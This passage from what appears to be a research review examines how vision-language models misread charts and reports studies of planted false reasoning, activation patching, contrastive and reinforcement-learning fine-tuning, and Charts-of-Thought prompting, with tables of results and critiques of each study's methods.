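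Another experiment tested how the models combine a bar's height with the axis scale. Suppose a bar shows 20. Raising it by one tick makes the answer 25, doubling the scale makes it 40, and doing both makes it 50. The researchers took the bar's activations from the chart showing 25 and the axis's activations from the chart showing 40, and inserted both while the model processed the chart showing 20. InternVL3.5-8B then ranked the combined answer (50 in this example) first among the four candidates in 99.6% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 90.8%. Neither source chart had that answer, so the models must have worked it out from the height and the scale.

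All the patching used only charts that both models read correctly before and after the edit. In the experiment on height and scale, this excluded more than half of the 10,000 sets of charts generated. It also excluded the charts where Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread a changed axis, its most common failure on these charts. The results therefore show how the models read a chart correctly, but not which step fails when they misread one.

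### When the model's own words outweigh the chart

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, with the image still available. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) put one false sentence at the start of that thinking and let the model continue. One ChartQA question asks for the sum of two bars, 0.29 and 0.17, which is 0.46. The false sentence overstates the first bar, which would make the sum 0.57. The model has adopted the false sentence if it answers 0.57 and recovered from it if it answers 0.46.

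They tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 ChartQA questions. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both with no added sentence and with a true one. As a control, they tried a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. In the last column, a text table replaces the chart, and the score covers only questions the model could answer from either. All figures are percentages.

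| Model | Right after neutral sentence | Right after false sentence | Adopted false sentence | Right after false sentence, data as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5 | 98.5 | 1.0 | 99 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 96.4 | 87.7 | 8.3 | 95 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 94.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98.9 | 78.4 | 12.7 | 70 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 88.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 | 85 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.5 | 73.8 | 13.6 | 94 |
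| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3 | 57.4 | 25.9 | 96 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.2 | 56.6 | 27.2 | 79 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 94.8 | 40.9 | 37.8 | 35 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 95.6 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 41 |
| **Average** | **96.0** | **69.1** | **19.8** | **79** |

The effect ranged from almost nothing for Gemma 4 to half of all answers for ERNIE-4.5-VL. On average, the models failed on 31% of the questions with the chart and 21% with the text table. About two-thirds of the failures therefore remained without an image, so most of the problem on charts seems to come from the models following the written sentence. On questions about photographs, replacing the image with text cut the failure rate from half to 14%.

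The false sentences in the chart questions misstated values printed on the chart, so a model could correct them by rereading a number. Bars without printed values might be a harder test.

Across charts, photographs and mathematics problems, Lyu and colleagues found that models attended to the image almost as much when they adopted the false sentence as when they recovered, but their responses rarely mentioned the conflict. Of 2,914 responses whose thinking settled on the false answer, 742 still ended with the right one.

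The researchers planted the false sentence, so their experiment shows what follows a false statement but not how often models write one unprompted. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) studied unprompted errors on spatial questions, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Seven open-weight models answered questions both directly and after short written reasoning. In 3,014 cases, the direct answer was right but the answer after reasoning was wrong. The last spatial relation the model wrote was false in 57% of these cases. In the three models probed, the probes could still recover the true order from the activations at the point where the model wrote about it, with 88% to 93% accuracy.

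Zhang then kept each model's written reasoning, without its conclusion, and mirrored the photograph left to right. Mirroring shifted the direct answers by 69.6 percentage points on average, but by only 3.4 points when the models were given the retained reasoning. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a related tendency in 18 models, which usually reinforced an early answer as they reasoned instead of revising it.

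### Weighing the explanations

When small models misread simple charts, the best-supported explanation is that they capture the evidence but fail to use it. Tartaglini and colleagues' probes recovered coordinates that the models then reported wrongly, so a failure of the encoder can't explain those errors. But a crowded published chart, with thin lines and similar colours, is much harder to encode than 16 points on a grid, and poor perception may still cause many of the errors on such charts.

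The text a model generates can't be the whole explanation either. On CVLAT, several models answered from known facts rather than the chart even when they replied with a single letter and no reasoning. In CHARTOGRAPHER, the stale predictions came with rationales much like the earlier ones, but the prompt contained only the new image and the question, so the model can't have copied the rationales from it. Generated text probably matters more after an initial error, when a model states a wrong value and then reasons from it.

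Probing and patching require access to a model's activations, which the makers of proprietary models don't normally provide. These experiments, on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, show that a VLM can hold the right information and still answer wrongly, so a wrong answer from a proprietary model doesn't prove that it failed to perceive the chart. The experiments can't show how often this happens in a proprietary model, or at which layer. Even two open-weight models of similar size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, differed greatly in their attention to the image.

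Swapping the image requires no access to activations, so Zhang also tried it on six models through their makers' services. When the new image contradicted a correct statement the model had written about the old one, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the image. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their own text, as the small open-weight models had. Those three ran with reasoning turned off, while Claude and GPT reasoned again before answering, so the difference may come from the extra reasoning rather than from how the models process images.

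## Can training or prompting make answers follow the chart?

Researchers have tried to make VLMs better at charts by training them further and by giving them more detailed instructions. To show that either method makes answers follow the chart more closely, they need to test the models on altered charts with and without the extra training or instructions.

### Training on pairs of nearly identical charts

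In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model sees one chart and question at a time and learns to reproduce the correct answer. Nothing makes it compare two charts that look alike but have different answers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, introduced a method called ChartCF that does. It prepares the training data in four steps:

1. Take about 10,000 synthetic charts from ECD, an existing training collection that includes each chart's plotting code, and choose one question per chart.
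2. Have GPT-5 find the part of the code that determines the answer and change only that part. The instructions ask for a visible difference, such as 15% to 25% or more for a number.
3. Run the new code to draw the altered chart, and pair it with the new answer that GPT-5 supplies.
4. Have GPT-5 mini score how similar the two charts look, from 0 to 100, and keep the 40% of pairs that look least alike.

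This leaves about 4,000 pairs. For the three-bar chart, step 2 might raise Cedar from 40 to 60 and leave Ash and Birch unchanged. At least one edit changed a legend label rather than the data, from "Optimal Influence Zone" to "Critical Influence Zone", so a model could find the new answer by reading text. When people checked 100 of the pairs, 98 passed.

Step 4 matters a great deal. Training on the less similar half of the pairs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CharXiv score from 61.4% to 69.3%, while training on the more similar half raised it only to 61.8%. Bao and colleagues conclude that very subtle differences act as noise in this kind of training. Introducing the subtle pairs in a second stage, after the easier ones, didn't help. The method therefore depends on differences that are fairly easy to see. The filter may favour some kinds of edit over others, since the pair with the new legend label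 scored 93 for similarity and a pair in which a falling line became a rising one scored 76.

### What the training rewards

ChartCF uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. Call the original chart I₁ and its answer A₁, and the altered chart I₂ and its answer A₂. For any answer A and chart I, let

r(A, I) = log [P_new(A | I, Q) / P_old(A | I, Q)],

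where P_old is the probability that the model gave the answer before training and P_new is its current probability. If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive. The loss, which training reduces, has a text term and an image term:

L_text = −log σ(β[r(A₁, I₁) − r(A₂, I₁)])

L_image = −log σ(β[r(A₁, I₁) − r(A₁, I₂)]).

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. In the three-bar example, the text term makes "Birch" more likely than "Cedar" on the original chart. The image term makes "Birch" more likely on the original chart than on the altered one.

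The image term discourages the memorising reader. If a model ignores the image both before and after training, r(A₁, I₁) and r(A₁, I₂) are equal, and the term stays at log 2, or about 0.69, however confident the model is in "Birch". The term falls only if the model becomes less likely to repeat "Birch" when Cedar is taller.

But neither term, as published, rewards the answer "Cedar" on the altered chart. A model that switched from "Birch" to "Ash" would reduce the image term just as well. So the objective discourages stale predictions but does not directly discourage noisy updates, which were the more common error in the CHARTOGRAPHER experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

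Bao and colleagues also trained on the same pairs with an objective called S-VCO. Its symmetric term presumably treats the altered chart and its answer as a correct pair too. Accuracy on CharXiv's reasoning questions was 43.3% with that term and 41.1% without it, but on 1,000 questions a difference this small could be chance.

*CFPO* (2026) applies a related idea to image reasoning in general. It suppresses visual cues inside the model and penalises the model if its responses remain as probable as before. This encourages the model to depend on the image, but the penalty can't teach it which new answer to give, because suppressing a cue doesn't create a new correct answer.

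### More accurate, but on unaltered charts

The table compares ChartCF with ordinary fine-tuning on ECD's 300,000 question-answer pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | CharXiv, descriptive | CharXiv, reasoning | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | None | 75.0 | 40.0 | 86.9 |
| | ECD | 77.0 | 40.3 | 86.5 |
| | ChartCF | 80.5 | 42.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 66.4 | 41.2 | 83.0 |
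| | ECD | 74.2 | 40.2 | 85.3 |
| | ChartCF | 75.1 | 44.4 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 81.3 | 43.1 | 85.4 |
| | ECD | 81.9 | 42.2 | 85.1 |
| | ChartCF | 82.6 | 46.5 | 85.2 |

ChartCF did better than ECD on CharXiv with all three models, although it used only 4,000 pairs and about 40 minutes of training. On ChartQA, only Qwen2.5-VL-7B clearly improved. The other two models changed by 0.3 points or less, well within the margin of error for 2,500 questions.

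Comparing ChartCF's 4,000 original charts with ECD's 300,000 examples exaggerates the benefit of the pairs, because most of ECD's examples added little. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 4,000 charts raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall CharXiv score from 61.4% to 65.9%, close to the 67.4% it reached with all 300,000 examples. ChartCF raised the score to 68.9%, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same charts achieved about 60% of ChartCF's gain.

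The pairs mattered more for reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on those 4,000 charts lowered accuracy on the reasoning questions from 41.2% to 39.2%, whereas ChartCF raised it to 44.4%. Adding the altered charts as ordinary training examples gave only 39.4%, so the benefit seems to come from contrasting the two charts in each pair rather than from having more charts.

Bao and colleagues changed only the language model's weights and left the visual encoder unchanged. ChartCF's gains therefore fit the evidence from probes that small models often encode what a chart shows but fail to use it.

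They did not test whether the trained models' answers follow changes in the data. All five of their benchmarks use ordinary, unpaired charts. On ECDBench, which comes from the same project as the training charts, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 11 and 14 points, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.4. The legend fine-tuning by Zhang and colleagues also does not show whether answers follow changes in the data.

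CHARTOGRAPHER could provide the missing test for ChartCF. Jiang and colleagues have already run it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B without the extra training, so the same test could be run on the trained versions.

It is hard to predict how well models trained on ChartCF would do on CHARTOGRAPHER, because the edits differ. ChartCF changes only the parts of a chart that determine the answer, while CHARTOGRAPHER fills the whole table with new values. When Bao and colleagues trained on pairs in which unrelated data points and colours also changed, the overall CharXiv score was 64.6%, compared with 67.1% for the same number of clean pairs. This shows that such pairs are worse for training, but not how well a model trained on clean pairs would answer questions about charts with unrelated changes. Every ChartCF pair also changes the answer, so the training never directly rewards a model for keeping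 its answer when an irrelevant bar changes.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning lets a model write its own responses and rewards the good ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chart-RL*, applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model. For each question, the model writes eight responses. A program gives a response 1 point if its answer is close enough to the known value and 0 if not, and a separate reward covers the required format. The training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

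advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they get the same accuracy reward, so that reward does not contribute to training.

This helps explain why training on difficult questions worked better. On 6,200 charts with simple lookup questions, the model soon reached about 90% accuracy in training. If all the questions were equally hard, it would then get all eight answers to a question right 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The harder set had 448 CharXiv charts with multi-step questions. Accuracy there started near 20%, so under the same assumption all eight answers would be wrong only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Training on the easy charts slightly lowered accuracy on two other benchmarks,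 while training on the hard ones raised it from 35.2% to 41.1% on MultiChartQA, which asks about several charts at once, and from 36.4% to 40.6% on ChartInsights, a test of basic chart-reading tasks.

Training on ten of the hard charts produced about two-thirds of both gains. Ten charts can't teach a model much about the variety of chart designs, so the training probably helped the model make better use of abilities it already had. The training's success also depends on correct answers to check against. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own majority answers instead, accuracy fell.

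To test robustness, the Chart-RL researchers used RobustCQA, the collection of redrawn charts by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. They compared Chart-RL with supervised fine-tuning in 25 categories. Chart-RL scored higher in 18 categories, the same in five, and lower in two, logarithmic scales and scaling changes. The table gives some of the results, in per cent:

| Drawing | Supervised fine-tuning | Chart-RL |
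|---|---|---|
| "Benchmark", apparently the original image | 47 | 52 |
| "Normal", apparently the default redrawing | 37 | 41 |
| Legend moved | 34 | 40 |
| Hatching | 28 | 34 |
| One colour scheme | 34 | 34 |
| Scaling changed | 34 | 32 |
| Logarithmic scale | 33 | 30 |
| Average of all 23 styles other than the first two rows | 33.7 | 35.6 |

This mostly shows higher accuracy, although the researchers read it as evidence of robustness. A robust model should lose little accuracy when the style changes, and Chart-RL lost slightly more than the supervised model. Between the normal drawing and the average of the 23 styles, Chart-RL fell by 5.4 points and the supervised model by 3.3. Measured from the original image, the losses were 16.4 and 13.3 points.

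The comparison also has a weak baseline. Supervised fine-tuning made the model less accurate on both MultiChartQA and ChartInsights, and the RobustCQA results don't include the model before fine-tuning. A stronger baseline, fine-tuned on worked solutions written by GPT-4o, came within 0.3 points of Chart-RL on ChartInsights, but the researchers did not report its results on the redrawn charts.

They suggest that mathematical transformations such as logarithmic scales may require additional reasoning patterns in training. This is plausible, since untrained models also do poorly on these scales, but the losses are only 2 and 3 points. RobustCQA has 400 questions, so each of these scores has a standard error of more than 2 points.

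All 25 categories keep the data the same, so Chart-RL's results don't show whether a model changes its answer when the data change. Because the results compare average scores, they also don't show whether individual answers stayed the same.

*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes Chart-RVR, another reinforcement-learning method, which rewards a model for identifying the chart type and reconstructing the data table as well as for answering correctly. Accuracy rose across six benchmarks and three models, with the largest gains on data unlike the training data. The method should also help on altered charts, because a correct guess earns less reward if the table is wrong, but testing a model on unfamiliar charts is different from testing it on familiar charts with new values.

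### Does higher accuracy bring robustness?

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this for spatial questions about images, such as which way an object is facing. They did not test charts, but used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as Chart-RL and a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The study tested five published models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning. Adding a false caption to the prompt or a false sentence to the start of the model's reasoning caused large drops in accuracy. Offering "I'm not sure" as an option generally lowered accuracy further, so the models weren't failing just because they had to choose an answer. Proprietary models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the same kinds of error but were less affected.

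Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves and tested it at intervals. Accuracy rose with more training, including on questions with misleading text, but the model's final answer increasingly disagreed with its written reasoning. In one example from the published models, the reasoning reached the false conclusion, but the model still chose the correct option. The models that best withstood misleading text were also the most inconsistent in this way, so they may have been robust partly because their answers depended little on their written reasoning.

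For charts, this means a correct answer after training is poor evidence that the written explanation is correct too. The result doesn't show that the answer ignored the image. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether the reasoning and the answer agree, not how the model reached the answer.

They also added a caption or an opening thought to 40% of the training examples. They made half of these additions true and half false so that the model couldn't succeed by distrusting all added text. Accuracy with false captions recovered almost to its level without them. Accuracy after a false opening thought improved less. The disagreement between reasoning and answers continued to grow.

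Rewarding the model only when its reasoning and answer were consistent and correct fixed that disagreement. But when the researchers combined this reward with the misleading examples, the model tended to learn to follow the true captions and thoughts, which was the easiest way to earn full reward. Random variation between runs also sometimes affected the results more than the choice of training data did. A gain from a single run is therefore weak evidence for a training method, for charts as well as for spatial questions.

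If training on false captions helps only partly with false opening thoughts, training on one kind of chart edit may not help with another. A model trained on changed bar heights, for instance, should also be tested on swapped legends and new axis scales before anyone concludes that it follows charts in general.

### Writing out the data before answering

Prompting requires no access to a model's weights, so it also works with proprietary models. Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, gave models a prompt with four tasks:

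1. List the numerical values on the axes and put all the data into a table.
2. Sort the table from highest to lowest.
3. Check every entry against the chart and correct any errors.
4. Answer the question using only the corrected table, comparing values one at a time.

They tested the prompt on the original VLAT and on a version with new data. For the new version, they randomised the values, adjusted them where a question about a trend or correlation would otherwise make no sense, and rewrote the questions and options so that the correct answers differed from the originals. The new version is therefore an answer-changing test, unlike the tests of ChartCF and Chart-RL.

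The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 53, with the VLAT score, which deducts points for wrong guesses, in brackets:

| | Altered VLAT, ordinary prompt | Altered VLAT, Charts-of-Thought | Original VLAT, Charts-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 34.7 (23.5) | 42.0 (35.7) | 42.0 (34.3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.7 (37.7) | 46.7 (42.8) | 40.0 (33.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.3 (39.9) | 50.3 (49.4) | 51.0 (50.2) |
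| People | | | 34.7 (28.8) |

The Charts-of-Thought prompt added between four and seven correct answers on the altered charts. One question was how many months coffee had been cheaper than in December 2014, and the correct answer was 12. With the ordinary prompt, the three models answered 5, 9 and 9. With Charts-of-Thought, GPT-4.5 answered 11 and the other two answered 12.

These models did not need the original data to do well. GPT-4.5 got the same number right on both versions, Claude did almost equally well on both, and Gemini got nearly seven more questions right on the altered one. Gemini's gap suggests that the two versions weren't equally difficult, so GPT-4.5 and Claude may still have benefited slightly from memory despite their similar scores. Because Das and colleagues also changed the questions and options, nobody can compare a model's answers to the same question on both versions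 and count how many still fit the original data.

It is also unclear whether the prompt helps models follow new data in particular or read any chart better. Das and colleagues didn't run these three models on the original VLAT with the ordinary prompt. The closest comparison is the GPT-4 model that Bendeck and Stasko tested. It got 29.3 answers right in their experiment and 34.7 with Charts-of-Thought. That gain of about five questions on the original data is similar to the gains on the altered data, which suggests that the prompt improves chart reading in general.

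The prompt's fourth task also tells the model to rely only on its table. This is similar to the visual-priority prompt in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, which tells the model to treat the chart as the truth. The table-only instruction probably explains little of the gain here, because the ordinary prompt already told the models to use only the chart and no outside knowledge.

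Das and colleagues also asked Claude 629 questions about 52 bar and line charts from another collection. It answered 70% correctly with Charts-of-Thought, compared with 31% for GPT-4 in earlier work. They had no result for Claude with the ordinary prompt, so the difference could be due to the newer model rather than the prompt. On questions that identify a value by a visual feature such as colour, Claude scored 52%, compared with 87% for an older program built for such questions.

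The method's answers can only be as accurate as the table. Current models usually get the table's layout right. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the correct rows, columns and headers for 97% of 200 ChartQA charts. But a table with the right headings can still contain wrong numbers, as some of the same model's chart descriptions did in the experiment by Mahbub and colleagues. The checking step in Charts-of-Thought is meant to catch such errors, but it has the model that made the table read the chart again, so it will confirm a wrong value if the model misreads a bar the same way twice.
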